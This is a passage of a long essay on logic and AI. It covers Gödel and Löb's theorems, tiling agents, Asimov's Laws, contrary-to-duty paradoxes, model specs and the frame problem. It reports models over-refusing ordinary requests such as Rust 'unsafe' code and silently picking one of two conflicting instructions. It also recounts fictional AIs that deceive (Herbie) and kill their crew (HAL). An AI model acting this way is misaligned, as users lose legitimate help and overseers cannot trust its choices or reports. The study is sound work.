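The theorem does not support this. It concerns a consistent system whose rules determine what follows from its axioms. A language model has no such rules, and its output in one conversation may contradict its output in another. Li and colleagues also treat a system's inability to prove its own consistency as a cause of inconsistency. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, yet nobody has found a contradiction in it. Their example of a factual hallucination is a model that dates Joe Biden's presidency from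 2020 instead of January 2021. That error involves no undecidable sentence, and a short list of dates would prevent it.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) at least tries to check Gödel's conditions for a fixed model. It argues for coherence on the grounds that a model which always picks the most probable token has only one possible output for a given context. But having one output per context does not make a system consistent. A program that answers "yes" to everything also meets that condition, yet it affirms both that the bakery is shut and that it is not.

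Logic still limits which sentences a model can affirm. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token and must either affirm a sentence or decline to affirm it within a fixed number of tokens. A program can then check whether the model affirms any given sentence by running the model. But no program can determine, for every sentence, whether a consistent system with basic arithmetic proves it. The sentences the model affirms therefore cannot be exactly the theorems of such a system. The model must get basic arithmetic wrong, contradict itself, or fail to affirm some consequences of what it affirms. Incompleteness does not force the model to state a falsehood, because it can answer "I don't know" about those consequences.

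*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers a different proof that errors are inevitable. The proof lists all possible models, pairs each with a question, and defines the right answer to that question as something other than the model's answer. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The argument is valid if the right answers may be defined this way, as the paper acknowledges, but it gives no reason to expect errors on the questions people ask. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Gödel's theorems more carefully, presenting them as a historical analogy and stating that its own results do not follow from them.

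Gödel's theorem does apply where a formal system makes the final decision, as when a proof checker accepts or rejects a model's mathematics. The model can then get a theorem accepted only if it follows from the checker's axioms and rules.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

Suppose the bread robot acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that its action will get the family fed. The family asks it to order a replacement that uses the same system and the same rule. The robot must first prove that the replacement's actions will get the family fed. It cannot check them one by one, because the replacement will meet situations that nobody has foreseen. Instead, it has to show that the replacement will act only if T proves that the action works, and that whatever T proves is true. The robot cannot prove the second claim in T.

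The obstacle is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence A, T proves "If T proves A, then A" only if T proves A itself. T can thus prove "If T proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", but only because it can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 anyway. For a sentence it has not settled, T cannot vouch for its own proofs in advance. The theorem follows from Gödel's second:

1. Suppose T proves "If T proves A, then A".
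2. Add not-A to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove A.
3. If T does not prove A, then adding not-A causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. Only an inconsistent system can do that. Not-A therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves A.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A "tiling" agent would approve the construction of an agent much like itself, which would approve another, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A robot that reasons only by proof in T never orders its replacement because it never finds the proof it needs, not because it concludes that the replacement is dangerous. The robot faces the same difficulty when it considers whether to keep its own reasoning after a software update.

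The robot could approve a replacement that used a weaker system, T, if its own axioms included the assumption that everything T proves is true. But that replacement could approve only a robot with a system weaker than T, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

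### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also make a proof-based agent choose badly when the right choice is obvious. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss the standard example in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Suppose the robot can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches all proofs up to some great length for a proof of a sentence of the form "If the robot takes the 5, it gets x, and if it takes the 10, it gets y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

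Let S be the sentence "If the robot takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The robot's formal system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the robot can find a proof of S.
2. The robot then takes the 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because "if P then Q" counts as true whenever P is false.
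5. So if S is provable, S is true.

The system therefore proves S, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The robot finds the proof and takes the 5.

What the robot proved about taking the 10 is true in the logician's sense, because the robot never takes the 10. But someone choosing between the notes wants to know what *would* happen, and the logical "if" does not express that.

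One repair makes the robot first look for a proof that it will not take a particular note. If it finds one, it takes the note immediately. If the system is consistent, the robot can never find such a proof, because it would make the conclusion false by taking the note. This blocks the argument if the search is thorough enough, but the added rule has nothing to do with money.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

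People usually trust their future reasoning without a proof that it is sound, and a program might do the same. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical sentences and revises them as a theorem prover slowly produces results. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, where a contract on a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence turns out to be true. The prices must prevent any trader with a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

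For example, suppose the algorithm put a probability of 30% on each distant digit of π being a 7. If those digits behave like random ones, a trader could sell contracts on one digit after another and make money on average as the results came in. To stop this, the algorithm has to move the probability towards 10%, long before anyone calculates those digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probabilities converge, and that a sentence the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The algorithm also comes to assign a high probability to the claim that its axioms will produce no contradiction within any computable number of steps, and it learns to trust its own later probabilities. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because it restricts what a system can prove, not what it can consider highly probable.

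The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees include no time limit. It also does not completely solve the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is nearly certain not to take the 10 has little evidence about what would happen if it did, so its estimate for that case may be badly wrong. Demski and Garrabrant discuss making the agent try each action occasionally, which supplies evidence but also makes it do things it has good reason to avoid.

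A more basic objection to both problems is that learned agents do not choose by proof. An agent built on a language model picks its next action from probabilities learned in training. It could recommend a successor because the successor did well in tests, much as developers approve a new model. The tests may mislead it, but Löb's theorem does not prevent it from relying on them. Defenders of the research reply that proof-based agents are a simplified model, useful for finding out what sound self-trust would require.

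A learned agent can still choose the wrong note. Suppose it learns by trial and error, records the average reward for each note, and always takes the one with the higher average. Both averages start at 0, and it happens to try the 5 first. The 5 now has an average of 5 and the 10 still has 0, so the agent takes the 5 every time after that. Its estimate for the 10 is wrong only because the agent has never tried that note, and a single trial would correct it.

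## Rules that conflict

A machine whose beliefs are all true and whose reasoning is correct can still be given instructions that it cannot follow together. For example, one parent might tell the bread robot to stay out of the kitchen while the other tells it to make toast there. If two reports about the bakery conflict, the robot can look at the bakery to find out which is wrong, but no fact about the kitchen can settle which order it should ignore.

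### The Three Laws

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. Isaac Asimov worked them out in 1940 with the magazine editor John W. Campbell. He wanted his robots to be "machines designed by engineers", in words that Roger Clarke quotes, and engineers would build in safeguards. In paraphrase, the Three Laws are:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
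2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless this would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov then wrote stories about how the Laws fail. Some failures come from what a robot does not know. In *The Naked Sun*, a detective realises that a robot could poison someone if it did not know what was in the food. Other failures come from attempts to fix the Laws. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rushing to rescue people from radiation that ruins the robots but does not harm the people, so the manufacturer removes the clause that forbids robots to let people come to harm by doing nothing. A robot could then drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and decide not to catch it.

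In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two of the Laws of Robotics conflict. Powell and Donovan, two engineers on Mercury, need selenium to repair their failing life support, and Donovan casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some. Speedy is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law, and Powell says its "allergy to danger is unusually high" (quoted in LitCharts). Something near the selenium pool endangers the robot, and the engineers find it running in circles around the pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

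The story gives no formula, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 5, and the danger pushes it away with a strength of 80/d², where d is its distance from the pool.

| Distance | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | Speedy retreats |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | The two balance |
| 8 | 5 | 1.25 | Speedy approaches |

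Speedy therefore settles at distance 4. The balance fixes only the distance, so Speedy can circle without upsetting it. The balance is also stable, because Speedy returns to distance 4 after any step inwards or outwards.

The engineers put a chemical that can destroy Speedy in its path, but this only changes the distance at which Speedy circles. If the chemical raised the 80 to 180, Speedy would circle at distance 6, since 180/36 is also 5. A firmer order, with a pull of 20 instead of 5, would have shrunk the circle to distance 2. Powell finally walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy comes to save him because the First Law outweighs the other two.

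As written, the Laws rank obedience above self-protection no matter how casual the order is, so Speedy should have gone straight to the pool. It circles it because its makers built the Laws as forces of adjustable strength instead of a strict ranking.

### No harmless answer

A strict ranking would not have helped the robot Herbie in Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), because both of its options would break the same rule. The story introduced the First Law, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. A factory accident left Herbie able to read minds. It counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. For example, it tells the robot psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague loves her. Two scientists want to know what went wrong in the factory, but learning the solution from a machine would humiliate them, and withholding it would hurt them too.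 When Calvin discovers that Herbie lied to her, she confronts it with this dilemma, and it breaks down permanently.

Both sides of Herbie's dilemma fall under the First Law, so he cannot use the order of the Laws to choose between them. The First Law also forbids allowing harm through inaction, so he cannot escape by keeping quiet. But the breakdown depends on treating every harm as absolutely forbidden. A robot that compared the harms could choose the smaller one. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), Asimov gave his more advanced robots this ability and had them choose at random when the harms were equal.

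HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills most of its crew. Arthur C. Clarke explained why in his novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's designers had built it to process information without distortion or concealment. Officials then ordered it to hide the mission's real purpose from the two astronauts who were awake, and HAL developed something like a mental illness.

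The killings remove the conflict because they leave nobody to deceive. A rule against killing, ranked above both instructions, would have excluded that solution. A milder remedy would have been permission to tell the astronauts that part of the mission was secret, since that would have withheld the facts without misstating them.

### Ranking rules and overriding them

A program can apply a strict ranking in the way that a dictionary orders words. It scores each possible action by how badly it breaks each rule and compares the scores for the top rule first. It looks at the second rule only if those scores are equal, and so on. With 1 for a breach and 0 for none, Speedy's choices are:

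| Action | First Law | Second Law | Third Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the selenium | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn back | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two actions rank equally under the First Law, so the program chooses between them using the Second Law. Speedy therefore fetches the selenium, and the program never evaluates the danger to the robot.

That is also the weakness of strict ranking, because a robot ordered to fetch a pencil from a furnace would walk in to get it. The top rule causes another problem if it covers every risk of harm, however small. The bread robot might have one chance in ten million of knocking someone over on the way to the bakery. If staying at home carries less risk than that, the First Law requires the robot to stay there, despite the order to buy bread. Designers can make the robot ignore risks below some threshold, but they have to choose the threshold.

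Another approach treats each rule as a reason that stronger reasons can override. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross described moral duties this way and called them "prima facie" duties. The duty to help an injured stranger overrides a promise to meet a friend, but the promise still has some force, so the person who broke it should apologise. Someone has to say which reason is stronger. Lawyers have some general principles for this: a higher authority overrides a lower one, a later rule overrides an earlier one, and a specific rule overrides a general one.

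These principles can conflict too. Suppose the family tells the bread robot on Monday never to buy rye bread for Grandmother, and on Tuesday to buy her any bread she asks for. Grandmother asks for rye. The specific rule forbids buying it but the later rule requires it, so the robot needs a further rule about which principle comes first.

### What to do after breaking a rule

Even a consistent set of duties can appear contradictory once someone has broken one of them. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave this example in 1963:

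1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Nothing seems wrong with these sentences, but 1 and 2 appear to imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while 3 and 4 appear to imply that he ought not to. Translated in the obvious way, they contradict standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, which has an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

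Dropping the axiom makes matters worse, because a single conflict of duties in the usual systems then makes everything obligatory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. If telling and not telling are both obligatory, so is doing both, and since a contradiction implies every sentence (the principle of explosion), every other sentence becomes obligatory too. Another odd result comes from a version about a broken promise, in which you ought to keep the promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

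The two conflicting conclusions come from different rules of inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out:

- Factual detachment: from "p" and "if p, then it ought to be that q", derive "it ought to be that q".
- Deontic detachment: from "it ought to be that p" and "if p, then it ought to be that q", derive "it ought to be that q".

A logic that allows both kinds of detachment without restriction leaves Jones with contradictory duties, so most logicians have kept one and limited or rejected the other. Those who keep factual detachment say that sentence 2 describes only an ideal world in which Jones goes. But a man about to murder his mother may be subject to the rule "If he kills her, he ought to kill her gently". Factual detachment then gives him a duty to kill her gently, though he could still choose not to kill her at all.

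The other side ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst.

| Rank | Jones goes | Jones tells them he is coming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes |

On this approach, "if p, then it ought to be that q" means that q holds in the best outcomes where p holds. Jones ought to go and tell his neighbours, because that is the best outcome overall. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them, because the third outcome is better than the fourth. The two claims no longer conflict because they compare different sets of outcomes. A drawback is that Jones's staying at home does not by itself give him a duty to say nothing. Many logicians who take this approach therefore allow this inference once his staying at home is settled, for instance because he has let the last bus leave.

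Specifying times does not solve every case. A neighbourhood might forbid dogs, forbid warning signs if there are no dogs, and require warning signs if there are dogs. If there is a dog, the same conflict arises, even though the rules do not involve a sequence of actions.

Asimov's Laws have a related gap, since none of them covers how to make amends for harm. His robots can collapse on discovering that they have unknowingly harmed someone. A robot that may fail needs instructions for what to do after a failure as well as for how to avoid one.

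### A tie is not a contradiction

In the problem of Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, a hungry ass stands exactly halfway between two equal bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The problem only superficially resembles Herbie's dilemma. The ass could choose at random, since either bale would feed it, but any answer Herbie chooses breaks the First Law.

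The ass also differs from Speedy in that a disturbance usually ends its tie, because a small step towards one bale gives it a reason to go on to that bale. The balance between Speedy's rules returns the robot to its circle after every disturbance, so the engineers could not simply nudge it out.

A tie can still cause trouble when there is a deadline. In *Buridan's Principle*, written in 1984 and published in 2012, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport puts one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1. If the ass starts at x, let Aₜ(x) be its position after time t. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, which means that a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in the later position. Aₜ(x) therefore cannot jump from 0 to 1 as x increases, and some starting points leave the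 ass between the bales at time t. This is true for any t, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

Lamport's more worrying example is a driver at a railway crossing with no barrier. A driver who arrives early enough will have crossed before the train comes, and one who arrives late enough will still be waiting. By the same argument, some arrival time in between leaves the car on the track when the train comes. The usual suggestion, that an undecided driver should stop, does not solve the problem, because the driver must decide in time whether he is undecided, and the argument applies to that decision too. Random vibration does not help either, since it may push the driver into indecision as easily as out of it. Real asses survive because the fatal range of starting points is extremely narrow. Lamport suspected that indecision causes some real road accidents but had no data to show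 it.

Computer chips do face this problem. A device signals that it needs attention by changing a voltage, say from 0 to 5 volts. If the processor checks the voltage during the change, it may read 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits treat as 0 and others as 1. Engineers reduce the risk by giving the circuit that reads the signal more time to settle on 0 or 1. The chance that it hasn't settled falls exponentially with time, so if that chance halved every nanosecond, 30 extra nanoseconds would reduce it by a factor of about a billion.

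A tie is harmless once the inputs are digital numbers. A program can always compare two stored scores in a fixed time, and its programmer can have it take the first option if the scores are equal. A language model that gives "left" and "right" equal probability still produces an answer, because the program that runs it picks one at random. These methods break ties, but they cannot make a choice obey two incompatible orders.

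### Written rules for learned systems

Developers of language models also write rules, in documents much longer than Asimov's three laws. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions mainly by who gives them. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then the instructions of a developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Default guidelines, which developers and users may change, rank below these. A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one of the same rank. If two of the fixed rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

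Anthropic relies more on reasons and judgement. Its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, explains at length why Anthropic wants certain behaviour and asks the model to weigh considerations together instead of mechanically applying a strict order. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These restrict only the model's own actions, so it can always obey all of them at once by refusing. Herbie could not avoid conflict by refusing, because the First Law also forbids harm through inaction. The constitution also addresses HAL's conflict between secrecy and honesty. The model may decline to reveal confidential instructions, but it should not lie about having them.

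Firm rules are easier to predict and check, while judgement works better in cases that nobody foresaw. Developers use documents like these to produce and rate training examples, so a ranking on paper becomes only a tendency in the model. Unlike the ranking program described above, the network has nothing that guarantees a higher-ranked instruction will take priority.

### Testing rules against each other

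Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had three language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user with 30 minutes until a board meeting wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. They also added versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values, bringing the total to over 410,000 requests.

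Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it) and placed every answer on it. The standard deviation of the twelve positions is calculated for each of the two values, and the larger result is the disagreement score. A score of 1.5 or more counts as high, as when half the models score 2 and half score 5. Of 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

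Some of this merely reflects the companies' different goals. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok efficiency. Comparing the five OpenAI models is more informative because they share one Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues gave the Model Spec to three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked whether each answer complied with it. The researchers flagged an answer if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

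| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five OpenAI models pass | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

All five answers were flagged in 9.7% of the cases with the most disagreement among them, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. One would expect at least one of five widely differing answers to be acceptable, so Zhang and colleagues take this result as a sign that the document is often at fault.

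They found, for example, that the instruction to assume the best of users conflicts with the rules about dangerous information. If a request could come from an honest researcher or someone planning harm, helping may break one rule and refusing may break the other. Both rules belong to OpenAI's highest rank, so the ranking does not determine which to follow, just as the order of the Laws did not help Herbie. The fallback to inaction favours refusing, which would leave an honest researcher without help.

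The percentages depend heavily on the judges, which agreed with one another only 68% to 77% of the time. If one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. In one disputed case, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the refusal as acceptable because the Model Spec allows polite objections to requests that go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it as a violation because users may have their own material transformed. Five flagged answers could also mean that all five models broke a clear rule. Three of the five researchers belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and the study tested a competitor's document, though no other developer had published one as detailed at the time.

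The study gives good evidence that models given the same written rules take different sides. It does not show whether any one model would take the same side twice, because the score compares models with each other. The newest of the twelve models date from mid-2025, before Anthropic published its present constitution, so the figures may not describe current systems.

### Freezing, refusing and choosing a side

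The closest any of this comes to Herbie's collapse is a refusal, which ends the task but leaves the model ready for the next one. Refusals are unhelpful when a request only looks dangerous. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, some larger models refused to write code that used "unsafe" types, a standard technical term in the programming language Rust, while smaller models helped. Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology, probably because of a separate filter for biological risks.

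A refusal is visible, but when a model silently follows one of two conflicting instructions, the person who gave the other may never find out. In the tax cases described earlier, most models handled conflicting facts this way, choosing one without saying so and calculating the tax as usual.

Reasoning models can also spend a long time trying to reconcile conflicting instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, contradictions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it uses up reasoning tokens this way instead of picking one instruction at random. OpenAI gives no measurements, but it reports that early users found contradictions in their prompts and that removing them greatly improved performance. Its later advice for GPT-5.1 still included checking for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired result, leaving the method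 to the model, and using shorter prompts, which also leave less room for conflicting rules.

OpenAI's example of conflicting instructions is an assistant that books medical appointments. One instruction forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, while another requires the assistant to book urgent cases into the earliest slot without contacting the patient. If the assistant follows the second instruction, it books a patient who never agreed. The assistant must also look up the patient's record before doing anything else, but in an emergency it must immediately tell the patient to call an ambulance. If it looks up the record first, someone with a medical emergency has to wait.

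OpenAI fixed the second conflict by telling the assistant to skip the record in an emergency. For the first, it told the assistant to book urgent cases after informing the patient. But informing patients is not the same as getting their consent, so an assistant that follows the revised instructions exactly could still face the first conflict.

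## What changes, what stays the same and what matters

To obey a rule about harm, a robot has to predict what its actions will change and what they won't. When the bread robot carries a loaf home, the loaf moves, but the bakery stays where it is and the front door stays green. People hardly notice that they know this. A logic-based program can use such a fact only if its stored sentences imply it, and AI researchers struggled to achieve that without writing an enormous number of sentences. They called this difficulty the frame problem. Philosophers later borrowed the name for the wider question of how any thinker can tell which of the many things it knows matter to what it is doing.

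### Describing change in logic

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described change with a formal language they called the situation calculus. A situation, s, is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the program stores only some facts about it. A fluent is a property that can differ between situations, such as at(Robot, Bakery, s), which is true if the robot is at the bakery in situation s. The expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when p carries out the action σ, starting in s. The effect of buying bread then looks like this, with ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then":

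has(Robot, Money, s) ∧ at(Robot, Bakery, s) → has(Robot, Bread, result(Robot, Buy, s))

McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that if one person looks up another's number in the phone book and then dials it, the two will talk. Their premises included that the caller has a telephone, that the other person is at home, and that dialling the number of someone at home starts a conversation. The conclusion did not follow, because the first two premises described the situation before the caller opened the phone book. Nothing ruled out that looking up the number had made the telephone vanish or sent the other person out of the house. McCarthy and Hayes completed the proof by adding that looking up a number changes neither fact, but they admitted that such additions were "quite ad hoc".

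They also saw how many additions a larger program would need. Suppose the bread robot has 10 actions and keeps track of 20 properties, and each action changes 2 of them. That makes 10 × 20 = 200 pairs of an action and a property. The programmer writes 20 statements of change, one for each pair in which the action changes the property. The other 180 pairs each need a statement of no change, which researchers call a frame axiom. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, and still 2 changes per action, the programmer would write 200 statements of change and 99,800 frame axioms. The program must also apply a frame axiom ten times to prove that the front door is still green after a plan of ten actions.

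### Assuming that nothing else changes

Programmers had a practical way round this. McCarthy and Hayes suggested treating an action like an assignment in a programming language, where "location := bakery" changes one stored value and leaves the rest unchanged. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, later called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. Most symbolic programs use some version of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Researchers who wanted a program to *prove* that its plan would work still had to express in logic the assumption that nothing else had changed.

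The common sense law of inertia is the assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express the law in that form, because the law has exceptions that nobody thought of in advance, and in classical logic new premises never cancel an old conclusion. For instance, moving a chair does not change its colour, unless someone moves it into a vat of paint. The law therefore seemed to require non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, in effect considers every history that fits the premises and keeps those with as little change as possible. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy agreed with McDermott that formalising this kind of reasoning had "essentially solved" the frame problem.

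### The gun that unloads itself

McDermott soon had reason to reconsider. In 1987 he and Steve Hanks published a counterexample, the Yale shooting problem. A man called Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots at Fred. The premises are that loading makes the gun loaded and that shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Waiting has no stated effects. Everyone expects Fred to die, but two histories fit the premises:

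| Action | Expected history | Unwanted history |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | Fred dies | Nothing changes |

Each history contains two changes, both of them necessary. In the expected history, Fred has to die because the gun is loaded. In the unwanted one, the gun has to become unloaded because otherwise Fred would die. Minimising change therefore doesn't favour the expected history, and a program that relies on it can infer only that either Fred died or the gun became unloaded during the wait.

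Some logicians proposed preferring histories in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, whose death comes after the wait, but the wrong answer when someone reasons backwards. If a driver parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the rule implies that the thief took it just before the driver returned.

### Reiter's repair

In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter, building on earlier proposals, offered a repair that needs only classical logic. For each property F, the programmer writes one sentence of this form, a successor state axiom:

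F is true after an action if and only if either the action makes F true, or F was already true and the action does not make it false.

For the shooting story, with an action for unloading the gun included, the axioms are:

- The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action is loading, or the gun was loaded before and the action is not unloading.
- Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action is not shooting him with a loaded gun.

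Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and Fred dies. The programmer must also state that the actions are all different, since "wait" might otherwise be another name for "unload". The bread robot now needs 20 axioms, one for each property, which together mention each of the 20 changes once. The program can derive the 180 frame axioms, so the programmer no longer needs to write them.

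The repair depends on the words "if and only if", which are justified only when the programmer has listed everything that can change the property. If the axiom for the chair's colour covers painting but not falling into a vat of paint, the program will prove that a red chair is still red after it falls into a vat of blue paint. In its basic form, Reiter's method also assumes that actions happen one at a time and have definite outcomes, and that the programmer has worked out their indirect effects, such as a spoon moving with the cup it is in. Reiter's title called the solution simple, but added "(sometimes)". Later work dealt with many of the remaining cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

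### Three robots and a bomb

Philosophers had meanwhile taken up the wider question. Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, introduced it with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

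The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. Their next robot, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, and when the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications. It lists each one as soon as it finds it irrelevant, and is still doing this when the bomb explodes.

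Reiter's axioms would help R1D1 most. With them, a program can reason backward from the question of whether the battery will be out of the room to the facts it started with. It would never consider the colour of the walls, because the answer does not depend on it. The axioms could also cover the bomb, if the programmer included the fact that things on a wagon move with it. But the robot would still have to ask where the bomb will be, and successor state axioms do not determine which questions are worth asking.

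Dennett thought AI researchers had discovered a deep problem about knowledge that generations of philosophers had missed. Even a task that seems as easy as making a sandwich at midnight depends on knowing, for example, that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle. Nobody could store all such facts as separate sentences and consult them in time. People evidently use this knowledge somehow, so he thought explaining how was everyone's problem, and he objected to critics who treated it as a fault of AI alone.

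### Hamlet's problem and the regress of contexts

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who believed that much of the mind works by computation, asked how a robot could decide which of its beliefs to re-examine after it acts. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fodor argued that telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help, because anything might be relevant. In science, for example, a finding in one field can unexpectedly bear on a theory in another. Fast searching does not remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to suspect that the two matter.

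Fodor also questioned the law of inertia. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching off the refrigerator therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. The example shows that "most things stay the same" is true only for a sensible choice of properties, and Fodor wanted to know what makes a choice sensible. It does not revive the technical problem, because logic can express the change in one short sentence.

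The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of symbolic AI, argued that rules about relevance lead to a regress. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the relevant result is that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning. The robot therefore needs to recognise its context. But it can do that only by picking out relevant features of the scene, and which features are relevant depends on a still wider context. Carroll's Tortoise produced a similar regress by asking for another premise to justify every inference.

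According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, Dreyfus traced the problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. A system that did not look up stored sentences might then avoid the problem, but Dreyfus did not think abandoning sentences was enough. From the 1980s onwards, Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that reacted directly to their surroundings. Dreyfus complained that they responded only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant.

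### What the logicians claimed to have solved

McCarthy did not accept that these were all the same problem. He agreed with much of Dennett's essay, but wanted to keep "frame problem" for the narrow problem and suggested McDermott's term "prediction problem" for Dennett's. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, was harsher, describing the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to the original difficulty.

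The logicians were right that they had largely solved the problem they set themselves. A good way of stating what an action changes does not have to include a theory of relevance. Renaming the wider problem did not solve it, and McCarthy acknowledged that nobody had yet built a program that could reason in general from what it knows to what it should do.

McDermott answered Fodor more directly, arguing that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. Beginners at chess overlook consequences they could have worked out from the board. A robot may therefore stop thinking early and sometimes be wrong. Fodor replied that this does not explain where to stop. Even a robot that is allowed to make mistakes has to spend its limited time on roughly the right things, or it will do much worse than a beginner at chess.

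### How a language model ignores things

Nobody writes frame axioms for a language model. When the network computes the next token, it calculates a weight for each earlier token, using parameters fitted in training. Tokens with a low weight have little influence. A longer text needs more arithmetic, but ignoring a token takes no more work than using it, so the network itself has nothing like R2D1's list. It also avoids a regress of rules about context, because it doesn't look up a rule to set the weights.

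This also suggests an answer to the puzzle about fridgeons. People write a great deal about whether doors are open and almost nothing about particles that exist while a refrigerator is running, so a model trained on their writing learns to predict in terms of doors. The model's choice of properties comes from its training data, though this does not explain, in Fodor's sense, why the choice is a good one.

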